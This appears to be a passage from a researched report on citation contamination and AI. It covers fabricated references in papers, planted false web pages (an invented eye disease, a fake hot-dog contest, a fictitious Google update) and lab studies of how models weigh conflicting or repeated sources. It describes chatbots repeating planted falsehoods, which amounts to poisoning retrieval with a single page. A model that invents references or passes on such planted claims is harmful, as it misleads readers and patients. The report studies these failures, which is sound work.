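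Researchers rarely cite articles in predatory journals. *How Frequently are Articles in Predatory Open Access Journals Cited* (2020) used Google Scholar to count citations over five years to 250 random articles published in these journals in 2014. The articles averaged 2.6 citations, and 56% had none. A comparison sample from established journals averaged 18.1, and 9% had none. The study concludes that predatory articles have little scientific impact.

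Scholars pass over an obscure article partly because nobody they trust has mentioned it. A retrieval system doesn't filter articles this way, so in a data void, where few reliable sources exist, its closest match may be a predatory article.

Thorough human searches bring these articles in too. In a systematic review, researchers look for every study on a question and often combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis. Guidelines for doctors rely heavily on such reviews. Rice, Skidmore and Cobey (2021), in *Dealing with predatory journal articles captured in systematic reviews*, found no agreed guidance on what to do when a search turns up a predatory article. Reviewers risk adding bad data if they include it and discarding a sound trial if they exclude it. Articles from paper mills are a harder case because the mills try to make invented data look normal. *Citation Contamination by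 Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) notes that investigators have already flagged some of these articles in reviews of stroke treatments.

### Citing papers after their retraction

People should stop relying on a paper once it is retracted, or at least acknowledge the retraction when they cite it. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined citations to 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. It counted a citation as post-retraction only if it appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, which gave citing authors time to learn of it. In open-access articles, it found 13,252 post-retraction mentions, most of them single sentences, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

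Publicity makes works that cite a retracted paper more likely to mention the retraction, but hardly any retracted paper gets as much press as Andrew Wakefield's 1998 article in *The Lancet*. That article, which linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, is probably the best-known retracted paper in medicine. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (2019) found that 360 of the 502 works that cited Wakefield's article between 2011 and 2018 (71.7%) documented the retraction.

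The evidence on whether retraction reduces citations is mixed. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024) looked at 792 retracted articles with citations and found that 30% had more citations after retraction than before. But an article retracted a year after publication has had little time to collect citations before the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study that avoided this problem by comparing equal periods before and after retraction for 250 papers, and citations fell for 96% of them. So retraction probably discourages many authors from citing a paper, but those who still cite it rarely tell readers that it was retracted.

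A retracted paper can also influence work that doesn't cite it. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted paper, in which investigators took 35 articles that had described its methods or results after the retraction and examined 161 citations to those articles. In 23 of them, the author relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. A program that checked those authors' reference lists against a database of retractions would have missed the problem. AI tools that recommend retracted papers give the same information another way into new work.

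Retracted trials can affect patients' care. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) summarises VITALITY, a 2025 study that found 1,330 retracted clinical trials in 847 systematic reviews, which used them in 4,095 meta-analyses. The retracted trials changed the direction of the combined result in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and whether it was statistically significant in 16.0%. Evidence from 68 distorted reviews went into 157 clinical guideline documents. It was reasonable for reviewers to include trials that nobody had yet questioned, but only 5% of the reviews received a correction after the retraction.

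### 111 million references

The papers in these cases exist, but since 2023 authors who write with AI have also been adding fabricated references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The collections are the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science), and PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles. For PubMed Central, the study used a random tenth of the recent papers.

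The team first looked up each reference's title in two large open databases, allowing for small spelling differences, and matched 95.1%. Many of the unmatched references were news stories or reports, or had titles that software had garbled. A language model removed the non-academic items and extracted the titles again, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. The team then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

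A reference that still had no match was not necessarily fabricated, because databases miss obscure works. The team dealt with this by measuring change over time. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They treated that level as ordinary error and attributed the later increase to AI. The estimate for any month is

N = R × ε

where R is the number of references in that month's papers, and ε is the rise in the unmatched share since November 2022, adjusted for changes in which journals authors cite. For arXiv in August 2025, ε was 0.39% and N was 3,353, which implies roughly 860,000 references that month. The data stop there. The team projected the last four months of 2025 from a growth curve, so the annual total is partly a forecast.

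Several things suggest the estimate is low. It counts only invented titles, so it misses references that pair a real title with the wrong authors. Zhao and colleagues also excluded references without a title, which made up 18.2% of the data. They deliberately made their matching rules lenient, and accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed at least three citations to it. The nonexistent paper that Tay asked ChatGPT to find had 43 citations, so this rule would count it as real.

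The weak point is the assumption that AI caused the whole increase, though several findings support it. Fields and papers with more signs of AI writing had more untraceable references. Eight students also searched the web by hand, without AI, for 100 unmatched references sampled from each collection. The share they judged fabricated broadly agreed with the estimates.

The team found untraceable references spread thinly across many papers, which is harder to deal with than a few fraudsters. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more untraceable rose by only 0.1. The typical affected paper therefore has one or two fabricated references among dozens of real ones. Its senior author tends to have published less than comparable colleagues, perhaps because newer researchers use AI more or are less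 able to spot a fabricated title.

Other counts can look very different because they use different units. Nature describes an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computing conferences, which found that the share with a suspected fabricated reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. Those are percentages of papers, and a paper counts even if only one reference in a list of fifty is fabricated, whereas the audit's 0.39% is a percentage of references.

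### What moderators and journals caught

arXiv gave the audit an unusual chance to test its moderators, because Zhao and colleagues could examine 30,981 submissions that the server had rejected. By August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were therefore removing some of the worst papers, even though their job does not include checking references and they may never open the full text. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references still got through.

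Journals seem to have done little better. The team found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This figure probably makes journals look worse than they are, because it leaves out the fabricated references they kept out by rejecting papers. But it is strong evidence that editors and reviewers rarely look up the references in papers that do get published. A hospital librarian who kept finding fabricated references told Retraction Watch, a site that reports on retractions, "I expect this on the wider internet, but not in reputable scientific journals".

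A fabricated reference can look more real once a published paper cites it. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work that other papers cite, even when it cannot find the work itself. Zhao and colleagues found that references with only this kind of entry have become much more common since 2024. A careful author who looks up a suspicious title may now find it listed and assume the work exists.

Google Scholar indexes much of what looks scholarly on the web, including preprints, articles in predatory journals and papers that chatbots wrote. People who searched it for stock chatbot phrases, such as "as of my last knowledge update", have found papers whose authors had evidently pasted in the text without reading it. These searches can't show how many papers are AI-written, because they miss any paper whose author read the draft and deleted the phrase. AI help with the wording doesn't make a finding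 false, but a chatbot-written paper can be wrong throughout and still appear in the same search results as a careful study.

### Preprints compared with reviewed papers

The audit offers little evidence that preprints are the main problem. In August 2025, the estimated rate of fabricated references was 0.27% in PubMed Central's journal articles and 0.21% in bioRxiv's preprints. arXiv's rate was somewhat higher than the journals', and SSRN's was far higher, at 1.91%. These differences partly reflect the subjects, since social scientists and computer scientists had more fabricated references in general. PubMed Central accounted for 8,140 of that month's 12,738 fabricated references because biomedical journals publish so much.

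Of the 261,928 bioRxiv preprints in the audit, only 9,245 (3.5%) had any references that the team couldn't trace, and some of those references probably just contained ordinary mistakes. Journals or conferences had published 3,992 of the 9,245 preprints by December 2025. But reviewers focus mostly on methods and reasoning, and the audit didn't measure how many problems they catch there.

Preprints are faster to publish and correct than journal articles. Hsiao and Schneider cite a median of 224 days between submission and publication at medical journals, and a critic who sends a rebuttal to a journal may face a similar wait. On a preprint server, the critic can post a reply within days and the author can upload a corrected version. Wakefield's paper passed peer review at *The Lancet*, one of the world's leading journals, which took twelve years to retract it fully.

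However, a quick correction only helps people who see it. Servers generally label preprints as unreviewed and show when a newer version exists, but a retrieval system can lose these notices, as it lost the date in the lamp example.

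## False pages planted to test public chatbots

Some people have tested public chatbots by publishing a false claim themselves and waiting to see which systems repeat it. These planted claims are easier to trace than hoaxes on Wikipedia because the tester already knows that the claim is false, who made it up and on what day. But the tester has to put a falsehood where anyone can find it.

### An invented eye disease

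Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg lectures to medicine and psychology students, and few of them understood where language models get their information. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a Scientific American podcast interview, she says she decided to show them by tracing an invented word from its first mention to the chatbots' answers. The word was "bixonimania", the name of a supposed pink discolouration of the eyelids caused by blue light.

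She also invented a university and a lead author, because she expected AI systems to give extra weight to named researchers at institutions. Two posts on the blogging site Medium, the first dated 16 March 2024, introduced the disease. The server Preprints.org then received the first of two preprints, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and posted it the next morning. On 6 May it posted the second, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), which was written up as a randomised trial.

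Anyone who read either paper through would have realised it was a joke. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", according to Osmanovic Thunström. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* reports 92% accuracy in its results section, which it calls an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". One entry in its reference list is labelled "Fictional Reference". The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and the funding is credited to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery".

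The trial in *Bixonimania* recruited "fifty made-up individuals" and found the strongest effect in skin types Q and Z, although the Fitzpatrick scale it refers to runs from I to VI. Both papers also define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red light.

The plainest warnings come late, however. The first paper's abstract describes a rare disorder that affects about 1 in 90,000 people, and only a reader who knew the wavelength of blue light would find anything odd in it. A retrieval system that copied only the abstract into a model's input would have left out every joke. SEE Check, a fact-checking network in south-east Europe, wrongly reports that the paper's first paragraph said the disease did not exist, which makes the chatbots look worse than they were.

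### What the chatbots answered

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several chatbot answers from April 2024 that *Nature* had reported. Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease, bixonimania, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Peter Heilig's *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, a guest post for the Medical University of Vienna's library, adds that on 27 April, the day after the first preprint went online, Perplexity, a search service that writes its own answers, described how common the disease was.

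Some questions named the disease, while others asked about eyelid discolouration from blue light. Osmanovic Thunström's account of her own questioning is less alarming than the headlines. When she described pink eyelids, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled those out, said she spent a lot of time at a screen and mentioned blue-light glasses, but the chatbots still suggested other conditions before bixonimania. A patient who asked a single question about sore eyes would probably have got a sensible answer, and the people most likely to hear about bixonimania were those who had already rejected the ordinary explanations.

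### A journal cites the preprint

In November 2024 the disease appeared in a medical journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. In a passage on screen time, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and said that research on its mechanism was under way. They cited the second preprint, whose title ends with "an r-BS design". Even apart from the preprint's jokes, the citation doesn't fit, because the preprint describes a pink hue and the article defines dark circles as brown.

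The journal, Cureus, retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. Cureus says every manuscript goes through several rounds of rigorous review, and reports retracting 227 of the 108,394 articles it had published by the end of April 2026.

*Nature* reported the experiment on 7 April 2026. Three days later Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months, and took down the first as well. In the withdrawal notice, it gave the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content". It didn't mention a test or say that the disease is invented, so a reader could conclude that somebody had faked a trial of a real condition.

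Osmanovic Thunström told SEE Check that the dermatologists "probably asked AI" for rare conditions to include and never read the reference it gave them. SEE Check's introduction drops the "probably" and states that the researchers relied on AI-assisted searches, which is a small case of Greenberg's citation transmutation. An ordinary search could also have led the dermatologists to the preprint, because its title contains "periorbital hyperpigmentation", another name for the condition they were studying.

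Osmanovic Thunström also believes that the journal article made chatbots treat the disease as more real. That is plausible, but in the interviews she doesn't compare answers from before and after the article came out.

### The best hot-dog eater in technology journalism

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, ran a quicker test. Lily Ray, an expert on how websites rank in search engines, had told him that a single blog post could change what chatbots say. So he published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website that few people visit. The page ranked the contestants at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist, and put Germain first, with seven and a half hot dogs. The other contestants were invented journalists and real ones who had given permission.

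Within 24 hours, the ranking appeared in ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews summaries at the top of Google's search results. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Gemini reproduced the page's text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, but Gizmodo notes that Claude may only have been slower to pick up the page.

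Gizmodo asked again after the BBC published Germain's story. This time the AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. When Gizmodo pressed further, it mentioned a misinformation case but did not name the reporter. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical ranking of famous technology journalists. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT named Germain, traced the claim to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to the page.

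These better answers don't prove that anyone had repaired the systems. By then a search would also have found the BBC's story, which said that the contest was invented, so an unchanged system could have used that story to give a better answer. Germain's made-up list of traffic police who excelled at hula-hooping fits this explanation. When the host searched for the subject during the later interview in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the AI Overview still praised a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly used hoops to direct traffic.

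Planted pages sometimes fail. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider read Germain's story and then claimed on a web page to have won a later contest in Paris, but either Google or ChatGPT (Germain couldn't remember which) still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks the original claim had an advantage because the BBC story and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC story said it was false. If so, debunking a claim can help it outrank a newer one.

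Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Lily Ray's *The AI Slop Loop* reports that Google also blamed "data voids" and said it was trying to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. Germain had also found more serious examples. One AI answer described a brand's cannabis gummies as free from side effects, and others recommended hair-transplant clinics and gold investment companies based on those businesses' own press releases.

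### An invented Google update

Ray's own test is harder to blame on a data void. In January 2026 she published an AI-written article on her site about a Google "core update", a broad change to how the search engine ranks pages, that had never happened. The article included the claim that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews presented the update as real. When Ray asked about the pizza, the answer presented that detail as true too, and linked it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024, when AI Overviews had recommended glue to keep the cheese on.

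ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but warned that it did not match Google's official communications. Google was in the best position to check the article against those communications, but its search product relied on a stranger's blog for news about the company.

Ray wondered whether her site's reputation in the industry had helped. Germain's obscure site got the same result, so a strong reputation is evidently unnecessary, at least when no other page answers the question.

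Ray had seen the same thing happen to a claim that nobody planted as a test. In 2025 she asked Perplexity for industry news, and it described a "Perspective" core update from that September that never happened, citing the blogs of two marketing agencies. She thinks the claim started in one AI-written article and other automated sites copied it. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were still explaining how the update had changed search rankings.

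### Search or memory

Osmanovic Thunström designed her test to show students what happens when a falsehood gets into Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But the speed of the first answers suggests that the chatbots found the falsehood through retrieval. In 2024 developers needed months to train and release a model, so Perplexity's answer on 27 April could not have come from training on a preprint that was one day old. Even the first Medium post was only six weeks old by then. The hot-dog ranking and the leftover pizza reached chatbots within a day, so they must have come through retrieval as well.

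The later answers are harder to explain. Scientific American and Smithsonian indicate that chatbots were still suggesting bixonimania in 2025. By then, a newer model could have been trained on the blog posts and preprints, or it could equally have found them by searching, because the preprints were still online.

A tester could separate the effects of search and training by asking again with the search tool switched off, or by giving search to a model whose training ended before March 2024. Osmanovic Thunström mentions neither check in her interviews.

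Ray says the invented articles about the September update are now part of the training data. But the articles are still in the search indexes, so we can't tell from her evidence whether the answers came from training data or from search.

### What a few prompts can establish

These tests prove that a single false page can change the answers of widely used chatbots. They can't show how often this happens.

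None of these tests had a control like the withheld entries in Thompson and Hanley's Wikipedia trial. Someone testing chatbots could create one by inventing two diseases, posting about only one and asking about both. This would help because a chatbot may treat a made-up term as real even when no page mentions it. Copilot called bixonimania intriguing and rare, but a model might write that about any unfamiliar disease. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that it drew on the planted pages, unless the question had already mentioned it. The lack of a control hardly matters for the hot-dog ranking, since without the planted page no model would have claimed that Germain won a contest in South Dakota.

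Leading questions are a related problem. Osmanovic Thunström steered the chatbots past the more likely diagnoses, and Ray brought up the pizza in the second question. Real users also ask leading questions, especially about a symptom they have already looked up, so the answers are still informative. But they don't show how the chatbots would answer an ordinary first question.

Germain deliberately chose a subject that one page could dominate. Gizmodo notes that Google's search data for it is a flat line. The result probably carries over to other subjects that few people have written about, such as rare diseases or new products. It is weak evidence about well-covered subjects, and Germain expects AI to do well on a question like "What were Plato's big ideas?", where many sources agree.

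The published accounts also consist mostly of striking answers, without a count of how many questions the testers asked. Stings on academic journals have reported such counts. In 2013 John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent a badly flawed paper to 304 open-access publishers and that 157 journals had accepted it. Without a total, even a good result is hard to interpret. If a chatbot gave the right answer three times out of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63% by the usual 95% standard. The hot-dog test therefore doesn't show that Claude is immune to planted pages. Publicized tests are also a biased sample, because a chatbot that ignores a fake page is less newsworthy.

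Finally, companies have since replaced the models tested. Ray saw signs of improvement in early 2026 when she asked ChatGPT about a real Google update. The paid version, GPT-5.4, went through six rounds of reasoning, added the names of recognised experts to its queries and limited some searches to their pages. But this wasn't a test with a planted false page, and Ray found the free version, which most people use, less careful.

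### Planting falsehoods in public

All three testers risked misleading strangers who had not agreed to take part. Researchers who show false claims to volunteers in a laboratory can tell them the truth at the end, but Osmanovic Thunström could not, because she had no way of knowing who had read the preprints or asked a chatbot about their eyelids.

She says she consulted physicians and patients to do as little damage as possible. The invented name also made copies easy to find. But according to the first preprint, doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and most patients recover after two weeks of wearing blue-light glasses. Someone with an eye infection could have read that, or a chatbot's summary of it, and bought glasses instead of seeing a doctor. *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI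 incidents, describes the experiment as designed to be low-risk but calls its real-world effect a clear harm. AI wrote the entry, so it carries little authority, but the worry about harm is reasonable.

The other two testers took smaller risks. Germain chose hot dogs as a topic partly because a page claiming the title of best technology reporter might have been unethical, and revealed the trick within weeks. Ray deleted her article when she learned that news feeds and other sites were spreading it. Osmanovic Thunström's preprints stayed up for almost two years, long enough for the fake disease to appear in a journal.

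Covert experiments on the public have caused trouble before. University researchers once submitted deliberately harmful code to the Linux operating system to see whether its volunteers would catch it, which led to calls for new ethics boards in computer science. In 2024 a team from the University of Zurich ran an undisclosed experiment on a Reddit debating forum that banned AI bots. The researchers first argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, then apologised, as Swissinfo reported under the heading "Bad science is bad ethics". The same complaint could fairly be made about planted pages. The public bears the risk however good the design is, and that risk is harder to justify if the test can't measure a failure rate or show whether a chatbot's answer came from search or memory.

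The best argument for planting false pages is that outsiders have no other way to test a complete public service. An experiment on a closed collection of documents deceives nobody, but it can't show how Google's live search treats a new page. People with products to sell also plant false pages already, without publishing an explanation afterwards.

A tester can still limit the harm by choosing a harmless subject, giving a third party a dated plan and setting a date to remove the page. The tester should then post a plain correction at the same address, because every copy that kept the link will lead there. Someone who follows the Cureus article's reference today learns that the preprint was fabricated, but not that the disease doesn't exist.

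## Experiments on how models weigh conflicting sources

In laboratory experiments, researchers can supply every document a model reads, change one and ask the same question again. Tests on public chatbots lack this control. Most of the laboratory experiments leave out the search step, so they show how a model handles a bad source it has been given.

### Relevance before references

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied which web pages sway a model when pages disagree. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to collect real paragraphs supporting each answer. They then gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model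 gave the answer that paragraph supported. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones, in both orders, because a text's position can affect the result.

The five models dated from 2023 and included GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2. To test what affected a paragraph's win rate, the researchers edited the paragraphs and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone either left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence to state that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the sentence contained no evidence. In the lamp example, the newsletter's headline nearly repeated the query, which could have helped the newsletter both in the search ranking and with the model.

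### A false document against a correct memory

Wan and colleagues told the models to ignore what they already knew. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested what happens when a document contradicts a model's memory. They asked six models 1,294 questions on topics such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, first with no document and then with one in which they had changed the answer.

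Wu and colleagues tested what models do when their own answer is right and the document they are given is wrong. GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and its own 33% of the time. Claude Opus gave the document's answer 31% of the time and its own 59% of the time. These rates don't measure how often chatbots mislead people, because the researchers deliberately used far more false documents than a normal search would return.

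The models were less likely to accept errors that were more extreme. When asked what year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee, GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory, one year too early. It switched to 1965 when the document gave that year, but kept its answer when the document gave 1899 or 2053. But laundered claims are often plausible, such as an inflated percentage or a finding that has lost its caveats.

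Models also followed the document more often when they were less sure of their own answers. Depending on the subject, each 10-point rise in a model's confidence went with a drop of about 1 to 4.5 points in how often it followed the document. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, where they measured certainty by how much a model's answers varied as they reworded the question. Both results suggest that models readily accept a document's claims in a data void.

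Still, models are usually right to follow the document. Correct documents raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 47% to 94% overall, and from 9% to 97% on the news questions. Wu and colleagues tried a rule that compared the model's confidence with and without the document and kept the answer with the relatively higher score. When either the document or the model's memory was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. But GPT-4o also stuck more often to a wrong memory when the document was correct (8.5% of the time, up from 2.1%).

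A false document also had less influence when it was one of several. GPT-4o adopted the false answer 58% of the time when given only the false document, and 38% of the time in a matching test where Wu and colleagues added four documents on similar subjects. Extra documents might have the opposite effect if they repeat the false claim, as copied web pages do.

### Thirteen models and an invented birthday

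Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effects of source authority and repetition. They gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims to 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

The experiments are designed to remove most reasons for choosing a claim other than its source. The people, buildings and companies are fictional, so the models can't draw on training data about them. The two claims are about equally plausible, and both appear in plain tables, so writing style doesn't affect the choice. The sources, also invented, are government offices, newspapers, private individuals and social media users.

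One trial concerns Sarah Kim, a fictional small business owner. The model reads tables with twelve entries about her, which agree on everything except her date of birth. It then has to pick one of two dates by answering A or B. In the version that tests repetition, the tables differ like this:

| Table | Named source | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|
| A | Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights | 14 August 1987 |
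| B | User @AthleticEvaporite3286 | 15 October 1986 |
| C | User @AthleticEvaporite3286 | 15 October 1986 |

The basic version has only tables A and B. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter, first without the source names and then with them. They define the preference for the source behind answer A as

SP = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources named)

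For example, if naming the sources raises the probability of the registry's date from 50% to 60%, the preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. The researchers average this preference over all the pairs and every order of the tables, to cancel out any tendency to pick the first or last table.

All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". Among named sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Every model also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. The preference for larger newspapers disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just reacting to large numbers.

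### The same post twice

When the same user's table appeared twice, as in the example, the preference moved towards the user by 30.0 points on average, and all the models now favoured the user over the government office. Identical tables from two different users moved it only slightly more, by 33.9 points. When the researchers named both users above a single table, the shift was just 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government office.

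A sensible reader would count a second source as additional evidence only if it was independent of the first. These models gave a lot of weight to a second copy of the same source, and an independent source added only a few points. In the lamp example, three passages that all trace back to one blog post would therefore probably outweigh a single careful study that found no effect.

Most of the models rarely declined to choose. In a version of the basic test that offered "Can't be answered" as an option, OLMo-2 7B gave that option a probability of 0.2%, although nothing in the tables could settle the question. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 46% when the sources were named and 59% when they weren't.

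Schuster and colleagues repeated tables exactly, but copies on the web are usually reworded. Li and colleagues found that paraphrased evidence made models more receptive than simple repetition did, so reworded copies may be at least as persuasive as exact ones. But their setup was different, and they didn't test a paraphrased falsehood against a government source.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested whether models rating posts from a simulated news feed show the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more after seeing it repeatedly. Only Gemma 3 4B showed a genuine version of it, so repetition may matter more when a model has to choose between two claims than when it rates a single claim.

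### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues tried the simplest remedy by instructing the models to assess each source's credibility and adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned fully to its original ranking of sources.

They then retrained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, using two copies of it. The first copy, the teacher, stays fixed and sees each conflict without repetition. The second, the student, sees the same conflict with one table repeated. Training adjusts the student until its answer probabilities match the teacher's. The student also practises on conflicts without repetition, so that it keeps its original preferences. Training minimises

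L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Nobody has to tell the model which claim is true.

The training data covered 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and individuals as sources. The researchers tested the student on 361 other entities, with government offices and social media users as sources, and added the instruction to assess credibility. When a government office conflicted with a claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the student kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government office. When a government office conflicted with a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

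The result is promising for a correction that takes less than an hour on one graphics card, but it comes from one small model and an artificial task. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate tables would have worked just as well here. They don't know whether the trained model would do any better on the web, where software can't easily recognise reworded copies.

The training may also have a drawback. The student responded more similarly to two users with one table each and two users named above a single table. That is fine if the second table is a copy, but if two laboratories had independently got the same result, a model that discounted repeated findings would undervalue the second one. The correction also restores the model's earlier preference for institutions, which helps only when the institution is right.

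### An invented term in the question

Users can supply false claims too. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a disease, a physical sign or a laboratory test. Physicians checked the cases, and the team gave them to six models, counting an error whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail instead of questioning it.

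The models made this error 66% of the time on average. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Making the models' output less random had no significant effect. *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, quotes a senior author saying the warning cut errors "nearly in half". The average fell by a third, although GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half.

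The models explained these made-up terms even though no one had planted pages about them, so some chatbots may also have described bixonimania, the invented eye disease, without finding the preprints.

The warning is easy enough to add that it is worth using, but errors remain in almost half the cases. It could also make a model reject real conditions more often, much as the ClashEval rule made GPT-4o ignore more correct documents. The average error rate also doesn't show how serious the errors were. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that such rates count a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol equally, although a clinician who acted on them would do different things.

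Some of the same researchers later tested 20 models on false medical claims in different kinds of text. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the models accepted false claims more often in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to do better, with exceptions.

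### Whether models respond to authority

The findings on whether a source's authority influences models seem to conflict. Wan and colleagues found that models largely ignored scientific references and neutral tone, while Schuster and colleagues found that models consistently preferred governments and newspapers. The results with discharge notes also suggest that authority has an effect.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the design of the tests. Wan and colleagues tested whether scholarly-looking text makes a model favor one side of an argument. They supplied the text of web pages without addresses, dates or headings, so a model often couldn't tell a health agency's page from a blog. Schuster and colleagues kept almost everything else equal and tested whether the name of a source has that effect. A model can ignore a list of references and still respond to a source name such as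 "Civil Registry". Discharge notes need no label because their format already suggests that a doctor wrote them.

Before its retraining, Gemma 3 4B favoured government sources over social media by only 3.4 points, about a tenth of the 33.2-point effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues could detect such a small preference because their tables were otherwise nearly identical. It would be easy to miss when comparing real web paragraphs, which differ in many ways.

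Newer models may also respond more to authority, since Schuster and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025. In the older study, a paragraph's similarity to the question strongly predicted its win rate for every model except GPT-4, which hints at a difference between models. But neither team tested the other's models, so we can't separate the effects of model generation and test design. Running the 2023 models on Sarah Kim's tables would help to separate them.

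Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to predict which ones it will follow. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a paragraph was, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models' answers agreed with. Schuster and colleagues compared the source a model called more credible with the one it favoured when sources conflicted. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was stronger but pointed the same way, and in 38 it pointed the opposite way.

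Even a strong preference for respected sources would not stop citation laundering. By the end of 2024, a journal article supported the claim about bixonimania, so a model that favoured journals over blogs would have had more reason to repeat it.

### Whether the cited document produced the answer

The researchers in these experiments could work out which source had influenced an answer, whereas users see only the citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the model used the document to produce the claim. For example, a model may remember that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and then cite a document that happens to agree. That citation is correct but not faithful, because it doesn't show the reader where the answer came from.

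Van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one part of the network at a time, and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation. An important early signal was a name that appeared in both the question and the document, such as "Uganda". The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

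This suggests that whether the model cites depends partly on a shortcut separate from how it produces the answer. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the parts of the network they had identified, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had missed, so those parts affect citing. But they studied one small model, mostly with one document at a time. They also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they couldn't measure how much citing and answering overlap.

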